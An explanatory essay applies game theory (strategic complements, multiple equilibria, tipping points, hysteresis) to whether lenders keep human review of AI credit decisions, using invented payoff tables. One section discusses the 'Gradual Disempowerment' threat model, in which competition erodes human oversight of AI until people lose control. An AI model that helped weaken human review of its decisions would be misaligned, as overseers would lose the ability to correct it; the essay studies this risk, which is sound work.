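# Strategic complementarity, tipping points and multiple equilibria in the automation of decisions by AI

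## Human review, automation and the game between rivals

Companies increasingly use AI for decisions that employees used to make, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Each company then has to choose whether a person still checks those decisions before they take effect. Some economic models treat this choice as a game between rivals, in which a company's gain from dropping the check depends on how many competitors have already dropped it. If the gain grows as more competitors drop the check, an industry can settle into a state where most firms keep human review or one where few do. A fairly small event can then move the industry from one state to the other.

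Lenders today make decisions both with and without human review. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks where AI tools score business borrowers and draft the loan memo before a group of bankers decides. These banks often use the tools without having updated their own rules. Upstart (2026), a US company whose AI models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of the loans made through its marketplace in the second quarter of 2026 required no human involvement on its side. For personal loans, that covers the whole process from rate request to payout. For car loans and home equity lines, it covers only the steps up to approval, because some places require a human step before funding. The figure counts only completed loans, so it excludes applicants the software turned down.

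A lender has to decide whether a person must approve each credit decision. Review takes time and adds to the wage bill, but it catches some mistakes and may reassure borrowers and regulators. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on what rival lenders do.

### Advice, decision and the rubber stamp

AI can advise, by giving a score, a ranking or a draft to a person who then decides, or it can make decisions that take effect without anyone weighing them. The same score can be used either way, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

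The CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered the role of credit scores in lending in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Schufa, a German agency, supplied the scores to banks, which decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law wherever a bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reason, which was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Looking only at the bank's final step would have left a gap in the law's protection, because the bank formally made the decision but the score effectively determined it.

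The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a similar test. Its *Meaningful human involvement* requires that a person be able to influence the decision before it applies, and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Most of the employers the ICO looked at believed that their automated hiring tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager selected the candidates, but the evidence contradicted this. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. In practice, the manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red rejections are automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. If a bank studied its approvals but confirmed its refusals with little review, those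 refusals would be automated decisions too.

The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that if an organisation misidentifies which step is the decision, it will probably look for human involvement at the wrong point.

Here, human review means that a person with the time, skill and authority to change a decision checks it before it takes effect. A manager who clicks through a list of red scores does not meet that definition, and neither does someone who watches results on a dashboard and steps in after something has gone wrong, valuable as that may be. UK finance seems to be moving towards the dashboard role. *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority, predicts a shift from services that people direct themselves to services that they delegate. According to the law firm CMS's summary, also titled *The Mills Review*, staff would move from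 operating close to each decision towards approving and observing, and a firm could not satisfy the regulator merely by saying that a human remains "in the loop".

All this makes it hard to say how much human review there is. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and full autonomy in only 2%. The Bank and the FCA have since opened a 2026 edition, with results due by the end of the year (Burges Salmon, 2026). In the draft impact assessment in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO observes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that full automation is rare because people are still involved. It also cites a government survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they check the outputs and 67% said they check them significantly.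 These are firms' descriptions of themselves, and the hiring evidence gives good reason to doubt such descriptions. They also don't measure the automated share that the models need, which is the fraction of firms in an industry that have dropped human review; Upstart counts loans and the Bank of England counts uses of AI.

### Two lenders and a table

Two lenders, A and B, compete for the same borrowers. Each either keeps human review or automates, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows invented yearly profits in millions, with A's first.

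| | B keeps human review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| **A automates** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

The numbers could describe competition between two lenders. A lender that automates alone saves on staff but attracts the complaints and the regulator's attention, which leaves it slightly worse off than if it had kept its reviewers. A lender that keeps human review while its rival automates does much worse, because the rival answers in seconds and takes most of its applicants. When both automate, neither is faster, and price competition passes much of the saving on to borrowers.

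Game theorists call each of these profits a payoff. A firm's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other firm does. If B keeps review, A earns 10 by keeping it too and 9 by automating, so A's best response is to keep review. If B automates, A earns 3 by keeping review and 6 by automating, so its best response is to automate. B has the same payoffs, so the same reasoning applies to its choice.

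An equilibrium is a state in which no firm gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. This game has two equilibria in which each lender makes a definite choice, one where both review and one where both automate. If one reviews and the other automates, either would gain by switching to match the other. Both lenders prefer the equilibrium with review, where each earns 10 instead of 6. But when both automate, a lender that brought back its reviewers alone would earn 3 instead of 6, so neither switches.

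A lender's gain from automating is its profit without human review minus its profit with it. That gain is −1 when the rival reviews and +3 when the rival automates, so neither lender has a dominant strategy, which is a choice that is best whatever the others do. Choices are strategic complements when more of an action by others raises one's own gain from taking it, as in this table, and strategic substitutes when it lowers that gain.

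Small changes to the payoffs produce quite different games. Suppose that a lender automating alone earns 12 instead of 9, perhaps because the regulator takes no interest. Automating is then the dominant strategy, so both lenders automate and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose in addition that a lender reviewing alone earns 8 instead of 3, because borrowers with unusual finances seek out the only lender with human review. The choices become strategic substitutes, and one lender automates while the other reviews.

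| Payoffs | Gain from automating if the rival reviews | Gain from automating if the rival automates | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | −1 | +3 | Both review, or both automate |
| Automating alone earns 12 | +2 | +3 | Both automate |
| Automating alone earns 12, reviewing alone earns 8 | +2 | −2 | One reviews and the other automates |

In the middle row the choices are still complements, because the gain rises from 2 to 3, but there is only one equilibrium. To have two equilibria like those in the original table, the gain must start below zero and end above it.

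In all three games, a lender loses money when its rival automates, whether the lender itself automates or keeps human review. So evidence that automated competitors hurt firms that keep review is not enough to identify which game those firms are playing.

### From oligopoly to coordination failure

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced the terms. The paper studies firms that compete in more than one market, where a firm's move in one market changes its costs in another and so changes how its rivals behave there. Whether the move is profitable depends on how rivals react to more aggressive play, meaning a lower price or a larger output. The two firms' choices are complements if aggression by one makes aggression more profitable for the other, and substitutes if it makes the other prefer to pull back.

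Three years later Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, took the idea into macroeconomics. Economists had written several models in which an economy gets stuck with too little activity, although nobody in it behaves irrationally and no wage or price is rigid. The stories looked unrelated: one was about searching for trading partners, another about increasing returns in production. Cooper and John showed that they shared a skeleton. Each agent i picks a level of effort eᵢ and receives a payoff V(eᵢ, e), where e is the effort of everybody else. Two properties of V do the work:

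- **Spillovers** are the effect of others' effort on one's payoff, V₂ (the derivative of V with respect to e). They are positive if others' effort helps and negative if it hurts.
- **Strategic complementarity** means that V₁₂ > 0. More effort by others raises the return on a little more effort of one's own.

The pair separates rivals' effect on a firm's profit from their effect on its incentives. The three lending games depended on this distinction. Because keeping or dropping review is a yes-or-no choice, the gain from automating replaces the derivative. The general condition, increasing differences, covers both continuous and yes-or-no choices.

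Cooper and John proved that a game can have more than one symmetric equilibrium, in which everybody does the same thing, only if it has complementarity. (The last lending game has two equilibria, since either lender can be the one that automates, but neither is symmetric.) Complementarity alone is not enough. Let ρ be the amount by which one agent's best effort rises when everybody else's rises by one unit. For multiple symmetric equilibria, ρ must reach at least 1 somewhere, so that agents match each other's increases in full. Weaker complementarity amplifies shocks but gives only one equilibrium. After a shock to one agent, the total response is 1/(1 − ρ) times that agent's initial reaction, so when ρ is one half, the shock has twice its direct effect.

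When there are several equilibria and spillovers have the same sign throughout, the agents agree on which is best. They all prefer the one with the highest level of the action if spillovers are positive, and the one with the lowest level if they are negative. A coordination failure occurs when the agents are stuck in a worse equilibrium because none of them gains by being the only one to leave. Two automated lenders earning 6 each are in that position. But what is best for the lenders need not be best for everyone, because the table leaves out borrowers, who might welcome a loan in seconds or suffer from errors that nobody caught.

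### Losing control without a power-seeking AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even without the scheming AI described in much writing on the technology's dangers. They say that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. That reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Failures in one area then spread to others, for instance when companies enriched by automation use their money to shape regulation. Kulveit and colleagues expect this process to end with humanity permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly extinct.

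The economic part of the argument rests on competition between firms. Companies that keep strict human oversight, they write, would probably be at "a significant competitive disadvantage" against those that hand substantial control to AI, and might fail altogether. They add that AI is cheaper to scale than trained staff and faces fewer rules than human labour.

The claim of competitive disadvantage is compatible with all three lending games. In each, a lender that reviews earns less than a rival that automates (3 against 9, 3 against 12, and 8 against 12). Yet in the original game, review can survive indefinitely if both lenders start with it. In the second, it disappears whatever they start with, and in the third, one lender keeps it for good. The remedies also differ. In the original game, each lender needs only some assurance that the other will keep its reviewers. In the second, where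 automating is dominant, assurance is useless without a penalty or a binding rule, because each lender would break its word.

Kulveit and colleagues come closer to describing complements in two other places. They argue that firms and workers who expect automation will stop investing in human skills, which makes automation even more likely. Discussing culture, they say that avoiding AI puts a person at a greater disadvantage as more of social life runs through it. This second claim is nearly the definition of strategic complementarity, although it concerns individuals rather than companies choosing whether to review decisions.

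A formal model can test the logic of the competitive step. Given explicit payoffs, one can work out whether competition must remove human review, whether a state with review is stable, how large a shock would end that state, and whether undoing the shock would bring it back. The change may not be gradual, since an industry with two stable states may change very little for years and then change quickly. The payoffs themselves have to come from evidence about actual industries, including whether the gain from automating rises as rivals automate and whether it starts below zero.

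The models also assume that human review remains possible. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because AI labour may become too fast, large-scale and complex for people to oversee. A lender whose reviewers can no longer follow the decisions has lost the option of human review as defined here, whatever its rivals do. The wider steps of the argument also lie outside any game between firms. An industry could drop human review entirely while voters, courts and owners kept their influence over it, or it could keep its reviewers while the public lost political influence in some other way.

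## The basic model: when automating pays more because rivals automate

The game between two lenders extends to a whole industry. Suppose that a great many identical lenders each decide whether to keep human review, and let a be the automated share. The numbers are again illustrative. A lender with review earns 10 − 8a and a lender without it earns 7 − 2a, so the gain from automating is

D(a) = (7 − 2a) − (10 − 8a) = −3 + 6a.

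If no lender has automated, the first to do so would lose 3, so none does. If all have automated, a lender that brought back its reviewers would earn 2 instead of 5, so none does. Both a = 0 and a = 1 are therefore equilibria, and both are stable, because if a few lenders switched, they would gain by switching back. With 5% automated, for instance, the gain from automating is still −2.7.

At a = 0.5, a lender earns 6 whether it automates or keeps review. This is the tipping point, the unstable automated share above which automation spreads by itself and below which it recedes. With 45% of lenders automated, the gain from automating is −0.3, so automated lenders would earn more by restoring review. With 55% automated, the gain is +0.3, so lenders that still review would earn more by automating. The 50% state is an equilibrium only because each lender is too small to affect the share. If there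 were exactly 100 lenders, 50 of them automated, each automated lender would have 49 automated rivals out of 99 and would prefer to review, while each reviewing lender would have 50 out of 99 and would prefer to automate.

### Savings, errors and the pressure from rivals

It helps to split the gain into parts:

D(a) = s − r + βa.

Here s is the saving from dropping review (2 in the example), r is the expected cost of the resulting errors and legal liability (5), and β is the pressure from rivals (6). Setting D(a) to zero gives the tipping point, (r − s)/β, which is 1/2 in the example. The industry has two stable equilibria when r is larger than s, but by less than β.

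The pressure β is how much more profit a lender loses to its rivals' automation if it keeps review than if it automates. In this example, when all its rivals have automated, a lender with review loses 8 and a lender without it loses 2, so β = 8 − 2 = 6. If both lost the same amount, however large, β would be zero, the gain from automating would stay at −3, and every lender would keep review.

Since s and r are constants, β must also include any effect of rivals' automation on the saving or the liability. For example, if courts became more lenient about unreviewed errors once most lenders had stopped reviewing, β would include the effect of that leniency.

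### Why best responses rise

The straight line is only a convenience. The property that matters is increasing differences. Let f(x, t) be a firm's profit when it chooses x and its rivals choose t. The function f has increasing differences if, whenever x′ is higher than x and t′ is higher than t,

f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) ≥ f(x′, t) − f(x, t).

Moving up from x to x′ is then worth at least as much when rivals choose more as when they choose less. If x means keeping review and x′ means automating, each side of the inequality is the gain from automating, D, at a different automated share, a, so the condition is that D never falls as a rises. In the example, this requires only that β is not negative. For choices that vary smoothly, the condition is that the cross derivative, Cooper and John's V₁₂, is not negative.

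A supermodular game is one in which every player's payoff has increasing differences and meets some further conditions that matter when choices are more complicated than yes or no. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, credit Donald Topkis with introducing these games in 1979. Their own version requires that payoffs have an upper bound and satisfy a continuity condition, and that each player's own choices complement one another. A lender that chose both whether to drop review and how much to spend on software would meet this last requirement if better software made dropping review more profitable. When finitely many lenders each make one yes-or-no choice, the only condition to check is increasing differences.

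Increasing differences makes best responses rise with rivals' choices. Suppose automating is a lender's best response when 60% of its rivals have automated, so its gain from automating is at least zero. At 70% the gain is at least as large, so automating is still a best response. The same argument works with more than two options. If the lender's best choice does at least as well as every lower one, it still does when rivals automate more, so the lender never has a reason to move down. Topkis proved the general result, and Yildiz's MIT lecture slides, *Supermodular Games* (2024), give a proof of a few lines.

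This step needs only a weaker condition, which economists call single crossing. The gain from automating may fall over some range, as long as it never drops below zero after reaching zero and stays positive once it is positive. If D fell from −1 to −3 as the first firms automated and then climbed to +2, the industry would still have rising best responses. Evidence that early automation made review more attractive would therefore not rule out two stable states.

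### The least and the greatest equilibrium

The rule B takes a list of what every lender is doing and replaces each entry with that lender's best response to what the others are doing. An equilibrium is a list that B leaves unchanged, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

One list is higher than another if some lenders have moved from review to automation and none has moved the other way. Some lists can't be ranked this way, such as the one where only lender A has automated and the one where only lender B has. These two still have a lowest list above both, where A and B have both automated, and a highest list below both, where neither has. Every collection of lists has such bounds, so the lists form a complete lattice. Because best responses rise, applying the best-response map B to a higher list gives a result at least as high.

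The logician Tarski (1955), in *A lattice-theoretical fixpoint theorem and its applications*, proved that any rule of this kind has a fixed point, and indeed a least one and a greatest one. The proof is short:

1. Collect all the lists x for which B(x) is at least as high as x, and let u be the lowest list that is at least as high as all of them.
2. Each x in the collection is no higher than u, so B(x) is no higher than B(u). As x is no higher than B(x), it is no higher than B(u) either. So B(u) is at least as high as everything in the collection, and therefore at least as high as u.
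3. Apply B once more. B(B(u)) is at least as high as B(u), so B(u) belongs to the collection and cannot be higher than u.
4. Hence B(u) = u. Every other fixed point also belongs to the collection, so u is the greatest.

Turning the order upside down gives the least fixed point by the same steps.

Tarski's theorem doesn't require continuity, so it can handle yes-or-no choices, which change in jumps. The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists also assume quasiconcave payoffs (roughly, that a firm's profit has a single peak as its own choice varies). Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, did without that assumption. Without complementarity, there may be no equilibrium in which each firm makes a definite choice. For example, if lender A wants to do what lender B does, and B wants to do the opposite of A, one of them always wants to switch.

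Milgrom and Roberts recount that Topkis had already proved that these games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and had given a procedure for computing them. Vives studied the order of the equilibria in between and returned to the subject in the survey *Complementarities and Games* (2005). *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (Yu, 2024) credits Lin Zhou with the strongest form of the result, that the whole set of equilibria is a complete lattice. Yu found that Zhou's 1994 proof relied on a false statement about infinite lattices, then repaired and extended the result. The error does not affect games in which a finite number of firms make yes-or-no choices.

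### Climbing from below, descending from above

An industry can reach the extreme equilibria by simple adjustment. If every lender starts with review, which is the lowest possible list, and each then responds to the others, keeping review if tied, the new list cannot be lower than the old one. The responses to the new list are therefore at least as high as the responses to the old one. The same holds in each later round, so automation spreads or stays where it is.

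Automation also cannot spread past any equilibrium. The starting list is no higher than a given equilibrium, so the responses to it are no higher than the responses to that equilibrium, which are the equilibrium itself. The same holds at every later step, so the spread stops at the least equilibrium. If every lender starts out automated, adjustment moves down to the greatest equilibrium in the same way.

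When identical lenders face a yes-or-no choice, adjustment from either extreme stops at once, because reviewing is the best response if all rivals review and automating is the best response if all rivals automate. Suppose instead that each lender chooses x, the fraction of its decisions that take effect without review, and let m be the average of its rivals' choices. Suppose also that x adds (0.2 + 0.5m)x − x²/2 to the lender's profit, a formula much like one that Yildiz uses for people searching for trading partners. The best response is then x = 0.2 + 0.5m. Starting from full review, successive responses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, approaching 0.4. Starting from full automation, they are 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and about 0.44, also approaching 0.4. These two limits are the least and greatest equilibria, and since they are equal, the game has only one equilibrium.

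Lenders could arrive at 0.4 by reasoning alone. Each would choose between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever the others did. A lender that realises this about its rivals would choose between 0.3 and 0.55, and further rounds of this reasoning narrow the range towards 0.4. Milgrom and Roberts proved that, in any supermodular game, repeatedly ruling out inferior choices in this way leaves only choices between those of the smallest and largest equilibria.

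Milgrom and Roberts proved much the same for learning. In step-by-step adjustment, each firm expects its rivals to repeat their last move, an assumption they criticise for attributing "extreme foolishness" to the players. They therefore considered a much wider class of behaviour, including firms that use the whole history of their rivals' choices and firms that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In every case, the firms' choices end up between the same two equilibria, and when there is only one equilibrium, they converge to it from any starting point.

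These bounds rule nothing out for the lenders with a yes-or-no choice, because the least equilibrium is no automation and the greatest is full automation. Milgrom and Roberts note that the bounds can be this wide. Predicting the outcome then requires something else, such as the industry's starting point or a theory of how firms select among equilibria.

### When automation gets cheaper

Suppose better software raises s, the saving from dropping review. Each lender's best response to any given behaviour by its rivals is then at least as high as before. Every step of the climb from full review and of the descent from full automation is therefore also at least as high, so neither the least nor the greatest equilibrium can fall. Milgrom and Roberts proved this for any outside condition that makes higher choices more profitable.

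In the example with degrees of automation, raising the 0.2 to 0.3 moves the equilibrium from 0.4 to 0.6. This increase of 0.2 is twice the direct effect of 0.1, consistent with Cooper and John's multiplier.

The yes-or-no game reacts differently.

| s | r | β | D(0) | D(1) | Tipping point | Stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | −3 | +3 | 1/2 | All review, or all automate |
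| 4 | 5 | 6 | −1 | +5 | 1/6 | All review, or all automate |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | +1 | +7 | None | All automate |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | −7 | −1 | None | All review |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 | None | All review |

When the saving doubles from 2 to 4, neither stable equilibrium moves. An industry where every lender reviews would look the same as before, but a sixth of the lenders, instead of half, would now be enough to set off the spread of automation. When the saving reaches 6, a lender gains by automating even if no other has, and the least equilibrium jumps from no automation to full automation. An equilibrium that "never falls" as the saving rises can therefore stay unchanged for a long period and then change completely.

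Cheaper automation lowers the tipping point, while the stable equilibria stay where they are or rise. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, cite a general result by Echenique that an equilibrium is unstable if it shifts continuously, but not upwards, when conditions favour higher choices. So although half automated is an equilibrium at the original saving, we shouldn't expect cheaper software to move an industry smoothly from there to a sixth automated.

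### Equal incentives, opposite rankings

In the opening example, each lender earns 10 when all review and 5 when all automate, so lenders are better off with review. Suppose instead that a lender with review earns 10 whatever its rivals do, and a lender without it earns 7 + 6a. The profits are different, but the gain from automating is the same. This might happen if each lender that automated also helped pay for a shared system of machine-readable income records, which would make automated decisions cheaper and more accurate but would not help human reviewers.

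| | Rivals hurt | Rivals help |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with review | 10 − 8a | 10 |
| Profit without review | 7 − 2a | 7 + 6a |
| Gain from automating, D(a) | −3 + 6a | −3 + 6a |
| Each lender's profit when all review | 10 | 10 |
| Each lender's profit when all automate | 5 | 13 |

The two industries have the same equilibria and the same tipping point, and lenders that follow their incentives behave identically in both. An observer therefore could not tell the industries apart by watching automation spread. Where automation by rivals helps, lenders are better off without review, but a coordination failure leads them all to keep it, because the first to automate would lose 3, although each would gain 3 if they all automated. Which equilibrium is better for lenders depends on the sign of the spillovers, which cannot be inferred from D.

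Milgrom and Roberts proved a theorem that ranks the equilibria using little information. If an automated lender loses when others automate, all-review is at least as good for lenders as all-automated. When all review, a lender earns at least what it could get by automating alone, because review is its best response. Automating alone, in turn, pays at least as much as automating along with everyone else. In the example, these three payoffs are 10, 7 and 5. Where rivals' automation helps, the ranking reverses, and the proof requires only that a lender with review is not hurt when others automate.

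Lenders may disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the technology adoption games that Milgrom and Roberts discuss, users whom the old technology served badly prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, and users whom it served well prefer the one with the least. Similarly, a lender with poor reviewers could prefer the equilibrium with the most automation, while a lender with excellent reviewers could prefer the one with the least.

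### What complementarity leaves open

Rivals' automation raises the gain from automating in every row of the table of savings and costs, but only the top two rows have two stable equilibria. Establishing that an industry has a tipping point therefore requires an estimate of β's size relative to r − s, as well as evidence that β is positive.

In ordinary price competition, a firm usually gains by raising its price when its competitors raise theirs. Milgrom and Roberts showed that, despite this complementarity, several standard forms of demand give only one equilibrium, because a firm's incentive to raise its price further depends more on its own price than on all its rivals' prices combined. This corresponds to a best response that rises by less than one for one, as in the example with degrees of automation.

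The theory also depends on which choice counts as "higher", which the modeller can sometimes choose. In the two-lender game where one automates and the other reviews, the choices are substitutes. But if "higher" means automating for A and reviewing for B, A's gain from moving up increases from −2 to +2 when B moves up, and the same is true of B. The game is now supermodular, and its greatest and least equilibria are the two in which the lenders make different choices. Vives introduced this relabelling for two-player games, but it does not generally work with more players. Yildiz notes that it makes a standard model of competition in quantities supermodular with two firms but not with more.

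Vives and Vravosinos take the point further. If a modeller may order the choices after finding the equilibria, most games qualify as games of complementarities, so complementarity on its own predicts little. A modeller of automation can avoid this problem by fixing the order beforehand, with automating as the higher choice for every firm. The claim that D rises with a is then a factual claim that could be false.

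It could also hold for some firms and not for others. In a 2019 study of Belgian manufacturers, one of the tests that Vives and Vravosinos survey, Amiti and colleagues found that large firms responded strongly to their competitors' prices when setting their own, while small firms did not respond at all. The study covered pricing rather than review policies, but if lenders differed as much, a single β for the whole industry would overstate the pressure on some and understate it on others.

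## Tipping points and how a small shock can flip an industry

Identical lenders all reach the tipping point at the same moment, but real lenders would reach it at different times because some have more to lose from unreviewed mistakes. Examples include lenders that make large loans and those already in trouble with their regulator. So let r, the expected cost of errors and liability, vary across lenders, while the saving s and the pressure β stay the same.

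A lender gains from automating when s + βa is larger than r. Write F(x) for the fraction of lenders whose r is below x. If a share a has automated, the fraction that would now choose to automate is F(s + βa), and the industry is in equilibrium when the two agree:

a = F(s + βa).

### Thresholds and cascades

Every lender now has its own threshold, (r − s)/β, which is the share of the industry that must automate before it does too. If s is 2 and β is 6, a lender with r = 5 waits until half the industry has automated, and one with r = 3.2 waits until a fifth has. A lender with r below 2 automates even if no others have.

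Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out what follows from such thresholds, with riots as the main example. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot alone, one will join if a single person is already rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the next joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows. The crowds are almost the same, yet a reporter would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Someone who compared a country where every lender had automated with one where a single lender had could likewise mistake a small difference between the two groups of lenders for a large one.

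Chance can also produce such differences. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About half of these crowds end with one rioter or none, because they lack either the person who would start the riot or the one who would follow first. An industry of 100 lenders is small enough for chance to affect the spread of automation in the same way.

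Schelling developed similar "critical mass" models in the same decade. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling looked for all the states in which people have no reason to change, while Granovetter asked which of those states a crowd reaches if nobody has acted at the start. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Schelling (1978) also pointed out that people often respond to those around them instead of to the whole population, so a local concentration can reach critical mass by itself. For example, online lenders that compete mostly with one another might tip into automation while the share of automated lenders across the industry is still low.

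### How steep the curve must be

If another 1% of lenders automate when β = 6, s + βa rises by 0.06, and every lender whose r lies between the old and new values automates too. If these followers make up less than 1% of lenders, each wave is smaller than the one before and the spread dies out. If they make up more than 1%, the waves grow. The threshold between the two cases is βf = 1, where f is the density of lenders at the margin (the derivative of F).

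The product βf is also the slope of the curve F(s + βa) plotted against a. Equilibria lie where this curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the share that would automate equals the share that has. The curve starts above the diagonal if a few lenders would automate alone, and it ends below if a few would keep review whatever the others did, so it crosses from above to below at least once. It can cross more than once only if it also crosses from below to above somewhere, and its slope there is greater than 1. This upward crossing is the tipping point. (In the borderline case, the curve only touches the diagonal, with a slope of exactly 1.) Cooper and John's requirement that agents match each other's increases in full is the same condition for choices that vary by degree.

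In the running example, let r follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of lenders have an r between 4 and 6. Suppose also that lenders reconsider in rounds, each responding to the share it saw in the previous round, as in Granovetter's model.

| Saving s | Low equilibrium | Tipping point | High equilibrium | Part of a small disturbance to the low equilibrium left after one round |
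|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 0.7% | 35% | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 3 | 4% | 18% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 3.1 | 7% | 12% | Almost 100% | 78% |
| 3.2 | None | None | Almost 100% | – |

As the saving s rises, the low equilibrium rises and the tipping point falls until they merge at s ≈ 3.12, with about 9% of lenders automated. Beyond this point, known as a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, the only equilibrium left is almost full automation. Raising the saving from 2 to 3 therefore increases the automated share by about four percentage points, while a further rise of 0.12 increases it by about 96.

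Reversing the jump takes a much larger change in s than causing it. Reducing s to 3, or even to 2, leaves nearly every lender automated, because the high equilibrium still exists there. That equilibrium disappears only when s falls to about 0.88, where it meets the tipping point at about 91% automated, and nearly all lenders then return to using reviewers. This is hysteresis, where the condition that caused a jump must be reversed past its old value before the industry jumps back. It occurs in the model even though lenders can rehire reviewers at the old cost. If reviewers' skills had faded in the meantime, the saving would have to fall further.

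### More variety, smaller jumps

A bell curve with standard deviation σ has a peak density of about 0.4/σ, so the steepest possible slope is 0.4β/σ. With β = 6, the slope can exceed 1 only if σ is below about 2.4. If σ is larger, each value of s has only one equilibrium.

| Standard deviation of r | Values of s with two stable equilibria | Automated share just before the upward jump |
|---|---|---|
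| 0 (identical lenders) | −1 to 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 to 3.88 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.88 to 3.12 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.85 to 2.15 | 27% |
| Above about 2.4 | None | No jump |

The general result comes from *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007), which models people deciding whether to buy something that they value more when others have it. Several equilibria appear only when the strength of the social influence, divided by the spread of personal preferences, passes a critical value. This value is about 2.5 if preferences follow a bell curve.

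Variety has another effect, which works against human review. In one of Granovetter's examples, the average person joins a riot when 25% of the crowd has joined. When everybody is close to this average, hardly anyone riots. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2 percentage points, although the average person is no more willing to riot than before. With greater variety, some people join early enough to bring in the rest. Likewise, at s = 3.5, an industry of lenders that starts with human review keeps it if the standard deviation is 0.5 and loses it if the standard deviation is 1.

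An industry without a fold can still change quickly. With a standard deviation of 3, the automated share rises from 15% to 50% to 85% as the saving s rises from 1 to 2 to 3, because each lender's move encourages others. But the share would fall back along the same path if the saving fell. A steep rise in automation is therefore poor evidence of a tipping point. A better test is whether review returns when costs go back to what they were.

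The shape of the distribution also matters. In *Threshold Models Revised*, Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average interest in collective action to its distribution. Suppose half the lenders have an r of 3 and half an r of 7, perhaps because they serve different kinds of borrower. The mean is still 5 and the standard deviation is 2. At s = 2, this industry is stable with none, half or all of the lenders automated. If r followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, half automated would be the tipping point instead of a stable state.

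### A push, a change in costs and a change of mind

Different events can cause the same jump. *Tipping Points* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) distinguishes direct tips, where a gradual change in a variable leads to a large jump in that same variable, from contextual tips, where a change in one variable makes a different one jump. For the lenders, a direct tip starts with a change in the automated share itself, and a contextual tip starts with a change in something else, such as the saving or the liability. Changes in expectations need separate treatment because at first neither the share nor the costs have changed.

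Suppose many lenders rent the same decision software, and an update changes a default setting so that cases no longer go to a reviewer. With s at 3, the automated share starts at 4%. If the update raises it to 17%, automated lenders earn more by restoring review, and the share falls to 16%, 15%, 14% and 12% in the following rounds. If the update raises it to 20%, the share keeps rising, to 21%, 23%, 27%, 36%, 56% and 92%. Correcting the default after that would not bring review back. But the change must last long enough for rivals to respond, so an update corrected within days would probably have no lasting effect.

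In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther connect this kind of tipping to increasing differences and look for the smallest group whose switch would make everyone else switch too. In the example, that group is about 14% of lenders when s is 3 and about half when s is 2. Lamberson and Page argue that contextual changes often make direct tips possible.

**A lasting change in costs.** Suppose a court rules that lenders owe borrowers less for unreviewed mistakes than everyone had assumed, which lowers every lender's r by 0.2. This affects the equilibria in the same way as raising s by 0.2. If s was 2, the automated share rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, which hardly anyone notices. If s was 3, the ruling pushes the industry past the fold.

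Even then, the change starts slowly. The share takes seven rounds to rise from 4% to 16%, then only four more to reach 81%. If a higher court overturned the ruling during those seven rounds, human review would recover, because the share would still be below the old tipping point of 18%. By the eighth round the share would have passed that point, and overturning the ruling would no longer bring human review back. The time a regulator has to respond therefore depends on how often lenders revisit their policies, which the model doesn't specify.

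A change in expectations can decide which equilibrium the industry heads for. Lenders that plan ahead respond to the share of the industry they expect to be automated, so the share that automates is F(s + β × expected share). At s = 3, if all lenders expect 10% of the industry to be automated, only 8% automate. If they expect 25%, 31% automate, which seems to confirm their forecast and even exceeds it.

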